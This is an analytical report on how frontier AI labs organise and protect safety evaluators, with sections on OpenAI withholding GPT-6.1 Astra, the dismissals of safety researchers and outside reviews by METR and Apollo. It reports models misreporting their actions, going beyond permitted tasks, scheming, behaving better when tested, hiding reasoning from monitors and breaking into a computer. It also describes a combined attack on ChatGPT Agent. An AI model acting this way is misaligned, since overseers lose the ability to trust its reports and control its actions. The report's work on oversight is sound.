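In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone that senior is hard to ignore and knows the models well. But he also helped lead the research that the Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to restrain, which is the weakness of putting safety under research.

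#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's evaluators work for a division that its parent company, Google, can overrule. In 2025 Google DeepMind described two bodies it uses to review safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led its AGI Safety Council, which recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and projects against Google's principles. Both councils consisted of insiders, and an outsider cannot tell from their existence whether either could block a release that Google's management wanted.

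#### What outsiders cannot see

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do the evaluators report to? | Head of safety, under the vice president of research and safety | Not public | Not public |
| Who sets their budget, pay and promotion? | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who advises on a release? | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
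| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Unclear from the prospectus | Not public in detail |
| Who can overrule that decision? | Safety and Security Committee | Board | Google's management |
| Who sees unedited findings? | Not public | Not public; staff comments on risk reports reach the board and the trust | Not public |

The companies say the most about the top of their reporting structure and the least about the evaluators' own managers, probably because a board's powers interest regulators and investors. But an evaluator deciding whether to press an awkward finding is likely to think first about the manager who writes their performance review. Two older industries have faced this problem.

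### Boeing's certifiers

American aviation law lets the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegate some of its work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing received a broader authorisation, under which the company chose and managed the certifiers while the FAA supervised their unit as a whole. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually held these positions.

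The certifiers represented the FAA when they checked a design, but Boeing paid them, and an ordinary manager could be responsible for both a certifier's career and the aeroplane's schedule. In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the certifiers who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

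The survey became public because a whistleblower gave it to the transport committee of the House of Representatives, which published its final report on the aircraft in 2020. The committee also found that some certifiers had known of problems unknown to the FAA, including a cockpit warning that did not work on most of the aircraft. The survey measured how people across the whole unit felt, so it cannot show that pressure caused any particular omission. But two years before the first crash, Boeing's managers had a figure from the survey that should have worried them.

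In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, partly over reporting lines. It alleged that certifiers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had reported to managers outside the approved certification unit, and that some managers had put undue pressure on them.

In 2019, Boeing created a safety organisation whose head reported jointly to the chief engineer and a new board committee. It also had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve individual certifiers and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

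The act also led to a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities to interfere with certifiers or retaliate against them. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is laid off first. A company can reorganise, add a board committee and come under a new law, and still leave pay under the control of people who could use it to retaliate.

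Unlike Boeing's certifiers, AI evaluators have no regulator behind them. A certifier who refuses to sign can at least cite the FAA's requirements. The panel's finding is more relevant to AI companies because an evaluator with less outside support will depend more on whoever sets their salary. A company could also copy the survey cheaply by asking evaluators every year whether they have felt pressure to soften a finding, and sending the answers straight to the board.

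### Bank model validation

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking such models. It introduced effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentives and standing to change a decision.

SR 11-7 asked that a model's validators generally not be its developers or users, and that they have no stake in whether it passes. Validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings. But the regulators did not think separate reporting lines were enough, and told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Because developers often knew the model best, they could do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed it critically.

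Separating reviewers from the team they review is not enough to protect their judgment, as a case at JPMorgan Chase shows. In January 2012, a trading unit that had been exceeding a risk limit adopted a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. A separate Model Review Group approved the model. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. It also found some evidence that pressure from the trading unit had rushed the reviewers and might have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The unit's trades lost about $6 billion that year, and a better review might have revealed the danger earlier.

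The reviewers had a separate reporting line but apparently lacked the standing to make the traders wait. An AI company could expect a similar result if it moves its evaluators out of research without giving them the power to delay a launch.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that failure to comply will not alone lead to criticism from supervisors. KPMG adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked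 to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The principle of effective independent challenge seems to have outlasted SR 11-7. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a brief summary, lists it among the new guidance's main themes. AI companies can still borrow the principle, but they should not present SR 11-7 as a standard that banks currently have to meet. The regulators also plan to ask for information about AI models, including those that act as agents, so banks may get more specific rules for the kind of system that AI companies build.

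### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The checkers at Boeing and JPMorgan backed down, but OpenAI's internal tests had more influence on a release decision in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not go ahead, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

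Tests had found OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reported that it tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the reports did not say which ones.

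None of these faults belongs to a category with a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch. The decision to withhold a more capable model with visible improvements, seventeen months after that update, therefore fits the promise.

It is much harder to tell whose authority the decision showed, because the news reports do not name the person or body that made it. They report only that researchers flagged the behaviour and that Jain explained the decision in public. Perhaps Jain's staff recommended against the launch and prevailed over product managers who argued for it, which would be strong evidence of the evaluators' authority. Perhaps Altman had already decided that the company could not risk another incident, in which case the test results gave him a reason for the decision but did not force it.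 The Safety and Security Committee might also have insisted. In its November account, OpenAI says only that such decisions may be reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, under the committee's oversight.

The circumstances also made it easier than usual to stop the release. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disclosed other incidents and halted some of its training, and Altman had just endorsed a call for slower development. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon. The company gave up one product among several at a time when a misbehaving release would have been unusually damaging. Stopping a model that OpenAI badly needed, in a year without such incidents, would be a stronger test of the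 power to stop a release.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model because of how the model behaved disappointed customers on the eve of a conference where the company usually presents new products to developers. Evaluators at other companies can now cite that decision when a manager tells them that no company would do this.

The power to stop releases also can't prevent harm that occurs before release. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. That implies a lower bar for models it doesn't ship, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, before any question of release arose. Evaluators therefore need a say over training runs and internal use as well.

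Outsiders could learn much more from OpenAI's decisions to hold back a release if the company published a short record of what the evaluators recommended and when, who made each decision, and who disagreed. It would also have to publish these records for releases that went ahead against the evaluators' advice, because a company that publicises only its refusals will look cautious whatever else it does.

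### What evaluators lose when they move away

Chen's case for integration should be taken seriously, because evaluators who work apart from researchers are worse at finding failures that nobody planned for. The early clues to the problems with both GPT-4o and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack were in their training. Evaluators who eat lunch with the researchers may hear about such clues months before a separate department receives a formal description of the model.

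Separated evaluators can lose influence as well. Researchers may see them as inspectors who don't understand the work, and tell them as little as possible. Ambitious staff may avoid a department that is far from the most interesting research. OpenAI's board committee illustrates the trade-off. It formally has more power over a release than anyone in the company's research organisation, but it may know less about the model than the most junior evaluator.

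Working closely with a product has not reliably given evaluators influence either. OpenAI's testers were close enough to GPT-4o to sense that something was off, but the company launched it anyway. Boeing's certifiers knew their aircraft intimately but had no safe way to use that knowledge.

The sensible course is to leave evaluators close to the research and move only the decisions that could be used to punish or silence them. They would still attend research meetings and have access to training records. A safety executive outside the research organisation would decide their pay, promotion and dismissal, and the board committee would approve that executive's appointment and removal. This would not need a large new department, but the committee would need at least one or two technical staff of its own to interpret the information it received.

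The committee should receive findings in the evaluators' own words, at the same time as management. The committee can't read every test result, so the head of evaluation would choose what to send, and any evaluator could add a finding the head left out. Management would send its comments separately. The safety executive could hold a release for a fixed period, perhaps a week, and only the chief executive could lift the hold early, in writing and with a copy to the committee.

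Whatever the reporting line, some evaluators would still soften their findings to stay on good terms with close colleagues. The committee's staff could check for this by comparing an evaluator's first draft with the version that informed the decision. If "we found" regularly becomes "limited evidence suggests" with no new tests in between, someone is softening the findings to avoid discomfort.

Budgets and careers also indicate how independent a team is, but more slowly. A team that loses testing time whenever a launch date slips is absorbing other teams' delays. The committee should also ask what has happened to evaluators who argued against a release. A company will have too few of them in a year for statistics to be of much use, so somebody will have to look at the individual cases.

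The simplest way to check whether staff could stop a release is to ask five evaluators, separately, who could stop one planned for tomorrow and how they would reach that person tonight. This takes an afternoon. If they give different names, the company has the power to stop a release, but its staff would not know how to use it.

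## Protecting staff who raise concerns

An evaluator who knows who can stop a release still has to decide whether to tell that person about a problem. This decision matters less in a planned test, because a bad score goes into the company's records either way. But the first sign of an unexpected failure is often one person's unease about a transcript. If that person keeps quiet, the company may have no other sign of the failure, so how many of these failures a team finds depends on its members' willingness to report them.

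Managers can't easily tell when staff are keeping quiet, because a team that is afraid to report odd behaviour produces the same empty log as a team that has seen none. To tell the difference, somebody has to ask the team's members directly, as Boeing did when it surveyed its certifiers.

### Where a concern can go

An evaluator's manager is usually the quickest person to tell about a concern, and often the best able to judge whether a strange result is just a bug in the test. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch date, and probably writes the evaluator's performance review.

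An anonymous internal reporting line removes some of the risk to staff who raise concerns. It works less well in a small team, where only two or three people may have seen the transcript at issue and any useful description of it will identify whoever complained. Investigators also need a way to ask that person questions without learning who they are.

Board members can overrule managers, but many work part-time and know little about individual tests. A regulator is independent of the company but may be unable to do much. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

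An outside evaluator such as METR can understand a technical concern and has no product launch to protect. But an employee may have to reveal confidential information to explain the concern, and neither California's law nor the pending federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to.

Going public can put the most pressure on a company, but it is the riskiest choice for the employee. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slower development, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Few evaluators will want to resign to report something they are only half sure about.

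Staff should be free to choose among these channels. Someone puzzled by a model's tone can start with a manager, but someone whose manager has rewritten a finding needs to be able to go straight to the board.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

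All three wanted people to still be able to check models by reading their written reasoning, as OpenAI's staff did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Over the summer, some employees of AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni told reporters that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

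On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, by Balesni's account, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with its investigation, denies being the source.

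#### What each side says

The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and each describes a different reason for being fired. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details of what he had said or when. He said that talking to METR was his job, and believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

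Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says that the three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the company's claim that they broke its policies more than once and mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

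On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had followed the company's working norms at the time, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with assessors.

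#### What nobody has established

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which policy covered it. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them was a source for The Information. The explanation for Wang's dismissal is especially unclear, because an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself.

The timing fits either account. After a secret design appears in the press, a company has an ordinary reason to investigate employees who talk to outsiders about model designs. But these employees had spent months pressing their leaders about those designs. Both explanations could be partly true if the three broke a rule and their managers were less forgiving because they were already tired of the argument.

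OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish its evidence, which might reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. But privacy doesn't explain why it would withhold a written explanation from the researchers themselves, as they say it did. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they leave the company unable to check what its staff said and the staff without a record that could clear them.

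Some of the damage to an evaluation team will occur whichever account of the dismissals is right. Korbak said that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Korbak has an interest in the dispute, and no published survey confirms the claim, but the fear is plausible. If staff don't know which action led to the dismissals, cautious people will assume that very little is safe to do.

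### Rules for people whose job is to talk to outsiders

An employee assigned to help an outside evaluator has to share some of what the company knows. If the only guidance is a general duty of confidentiality, almost any useful conversation could later look like a breach. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

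Anthropic has published a clearer rule. When it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's in October 2026, it told its own staff to share information with them, except for certain categories especially likely to leak, including model architectures. But this rule would have excluded much of what worried Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who feared that new architectures would make models harder to monitor.

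A good rule should therefore let staff raise a concern about a secret without revealing the secret. Suppose an evaluator notices that a new model writes down half as much reasoning as the last one. The rule could let the evaluator tell METR about the change and show examples, but require permission to explain the design behind it. A named person would answer requests for permission within a working day. If that person refused, the evaluator could appeal to the board's safety committee.

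The rule should also specify the approved messaging system and how long both organisations keep the messages. These records protect honest employees, but they also let managers read complaints about themselves. Staff need a separate confidential channel for such complaints, and the company should allow searches of the ordinary messages only for a stated reason.

Detailed rules will probably slow down previously easy conversations for the first few weeks. But informal norms give employees little protection if the company can reinterpret them after a leak, and OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is hard to rely on when staff can't tell what would count as one.

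### What the law protects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said it cancelled such terms for all current and former employees that May. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements could also penalise staff for speaking to federal regulators. OpenAI responded that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

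Those terms belong to the past, but thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also identified a gap in the law in a June 2024 letter. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap:

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU whistleblower directive |
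|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All employees who report breaches of law; for catastrophic risks, only those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and some others, including relatives who could suffer at work |
| What they can report | Breaches of law; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in many fields |
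| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act | The company, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| Status | In force | Pending in November 2026 | In force through national laws |

#### California

Internal evaluators who test for catastrophic risks very likely qualify for SB 53's broader protection, but the outside contractors that companies often use for red-teaming do not. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors from the bill's coverage among the changes to the bill.

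Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must reach the 50-person or $1 billion threshold that OpenAI's legal framework also uses, and it must involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping human control. A tester who worried about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would have had trouble showing that the risk met that definition.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports and responses with directors at least quarterly. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but to claim protection from retaliation they need reasonable cause to believe that their report reveals a qualifying danger or a breach of the law. As LawAI notes, someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the retaliation provision if the company discovered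 who they were and punished them. This gap matters most for unforeseen failures, because the first person to notice one often can't yet say how dangerous it is.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for an employee to win. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so an employee's lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

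This law would treat the OpenAI researchers' disclosures differently depending on whom they told. It could protect Balesni's warnings to a board member and an executive if he reasonably believed that the new designs posed a qualifying danger. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt would have much weaker protection because the law doesn't list them among those he could tell.

#### Federal and European law

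The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and more kinds of danger, and would set no minimum number of deaths. A successful claimant would get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill still leaves outside evaluators off the list of people to whom staff could make protected reports.

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that a separate House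 proposal would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules. It is unclear how that would affect SB 53's whistleblower section, which is part of California's labour code.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Staff may go straight to the authorities instead. They can also be protected if they go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, and in November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting them. The directive covers a wide range of people, but it may not protect an evaluator who raises a danger that no EU rule covers. It probably also offers little to staff employed only in California.

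### What to check

An auditor can start by comparing the written rules on sharing information with a month of requests to talk to outsiders. If nobody made a request although staff clearly spoke to evaluators, the rules are not being followed. If most requests were still unanswered when the evaluation ended, the staff who made them had to stay silent or break the rules.

Before dismissing a member of the evaluation team, the company should state in writing which rule the employee is accused of breaking, what they did and when. If the reasons involve confidential information, the company can describe it in general terms. The auditor should compare the written reasons with what managers told the employee and what the company later told the press, and investigate any differences.

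The employee should also be able to appeal to somebody outside the chain of command who can see the confidential evidence and reverse the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could appoint an outside lawyer to hear these appeals. To protect its secrets during the appeal, the company could suspend the employee's access but keep paying them. Balesni, Korbak and Wang wrote to the oversight groups only after they had lost their jobs, when a review could do much less to reassure their colleagues.

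The company should publish how many concerns staff raised each year, how many it resolved, and how many changed a test or delayed a release. Large developers in California already have to share reports from their anonymous channels with directors every quarter, so counting those reports would take little extra work. In a small team the numbers might identify someone, so the company could combine figures across channels or years. If the number of concerns fell suddenly after a controversial dismissal, the company would have reason to interview staff, because fear of speaking up would be a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in the models' safety.

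## Deciding what outside evaluators can add

Employees who talk to outside evaluators take a personal risk, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed, and their company risks a leak. Before accepting either risk, a company should decide what it wants the outsiders to do. They can test the model themselves, check the company's argument that the model is safe, or investigate something that has gone wrong.

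Someone should also record, next to each outside finding, whether the company's own staff had looked for the problem and missed it, already knew about it, or had never looked. If they missed it, the team probably needs different skills or methods. If they knew, the outsiders have confirmed the problem and perhaps made it harder to ignore. If nobody had looked, the company could have done the work itself by giving someone time for it. Companies seldom publish this information, so readers usually have to infer it.

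### Testing the model

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) argued that outside tests can verify a company's claims and may give a fuller picture of a model than its developer would find alone. It also thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Three cases from 2025 suggest how much outside tests can add in practice.

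#### A flaw that OpenAI had missed

In July 2025 OpenAI gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws. Alone, the flaws seemed of little use to an attacker because OpenAI had other protections in place. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

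This is the clearest of the three cases in which insiders had missed something. To see the danger, CAISI's team needed to know both ordinary computer security and how people can mislead an AI agent. OpenAI employs people with each kind of knowledge, so a lack of expertise alone may not explain the miss. A security engineer could reasonably have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a specialist in how people mislead models might never have heard of them.

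The public account comes from OpenAI, which has reason to publicise a problem it solved in a day. But the case is good evidence that an outside team can find a failure by working across two internal specialities.

#### A warning that Anthropic had already had

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deceptive behaviour before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than other leading models it had studied, and advised against releasing it, even internally.

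Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. It also wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in this and other early versions. It attributed the behaviour largely to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its setup, and said that further training had mostly corrected this.

Apollo's work was still useful, because an outside evaluator's advice not to release a model is harder to overlook than a colleague's, especially once it is published. But the advice applied to the early version, so it could not show how well the later training had worked, which users of the released model would want to know.

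#### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a less common arrangement in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

Anthropic's staff found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI's staff found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more mistakes.

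The tests mainly let the two companies compare their models. Neither company seems to have discovered a kind of failure that the other had never considered. Both already knew about sycophancy, for example, but a developer may decide that some flattery is unavoidable until it sees that a rival's model avoids it.

The comparison was also imperfect because each company had developed its tests largely on its own models. Both companies read the same research and recruit from the same small group of people, so they are likely to miss some of the same failures.

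#### How long a test takes

AISI sorts its tests by the effort they need. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they produce a surprising result, the institute adds another week or two of manual work. The deepest assessments, which use expert red-teamers and sometimes uplift trials, can take several weeks.

An evaluator with four or five days before a launch, as SecureBio had for Astra, can therefore do little beyond automated tests. These are also the easiest tests for a company to run itself. If outsiders have only a few days, it makes more sense for them to work on problems that need their particular knowledge while employees run the standard tests.

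Outside evaluators can test a company's safety systems as well as its models. According to METR's *Updates*, its 2026 stress tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Checking the company's argument

A company's risk report can be wrong even if every test in it is sound, because the conclusion may not follow from the results. Outside reviewers look for such gaps, and they can read evidence that the company keeps from the public. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

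*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by two employees and an external one by METR. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redacted parts mattered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion.

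#### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR was more critical in March 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for bad behaviour. METR thought the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also described some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of whether the model could disguise bad intentions in its written reasoning.

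Anthropic's staff had looked for this kind of behaviour, and their assessment had missed some of it. The missed examples were minor, but they were direct evidence that the tests were less sensitive than the report required.

Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report and sent METR the new version on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, still found places where more analysis would help.

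METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That reassurance now looks weaker because, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's computer during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The incident does not refute METR's conclusion, since it involved an unfinished model in a badly configured test, and the model seems to have thought that the computer was part of the exercise. But METR was relying on an absence of known incidents when neither it nor Anthropic knew about this one.

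#### The argument about automated research

METR's harshest judgement, in May 2026, was that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It had also found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no".

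The survey could establish little, as a version of the rule of three shows. Even if all 16 employees had answered "no" and were a random sample of a much larger staff, as many as 17% of that staff could still have answered "yes", at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The miscount therefore barely affected the strength of the evidence, though it suggests that nobody had checked the summary against the responses.

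METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had asked only whether a model could fully automate research, even though AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before that. Improving the survey would not have fixed this, because the people who wrote the argument had not considered that possibility.

METR had expected Anthropic to change the public report and wrote an updated review that allowed for the changes. This review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate.

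Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed. A company that reaches the right conclusion by a weak argument may reuse that argument for a later model when the conclusion is wrong.

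#### How fast AI was accelerating AI research

METR returned to Anthropic's reports in the autumn and reviewed the August one twice. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review, on misalignment, questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had done much the same in March and May. Perhaps Anthropic's conclusions were sounder than its arguments. A reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation may also find it easier to criticize the reasoning than to reject the result.

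The November review addressed the question that Anthropic had left out of its February argument. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this point, and invited METR to examine the claim.

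METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks. According to METR's own description, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

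They measured progress with Anthropic's own index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. Their best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it.

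METR treated these figures cautiously. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports disagreements within METR's team and a warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. The earlier rate might also have been unusually low, which would make the recent one look more dramatic. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered that estimate very weak evidence. In May, it had been equally doubtful about an employee survey that pointed to a low risk.

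Anthropic's staff had already noticed the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for a model called Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

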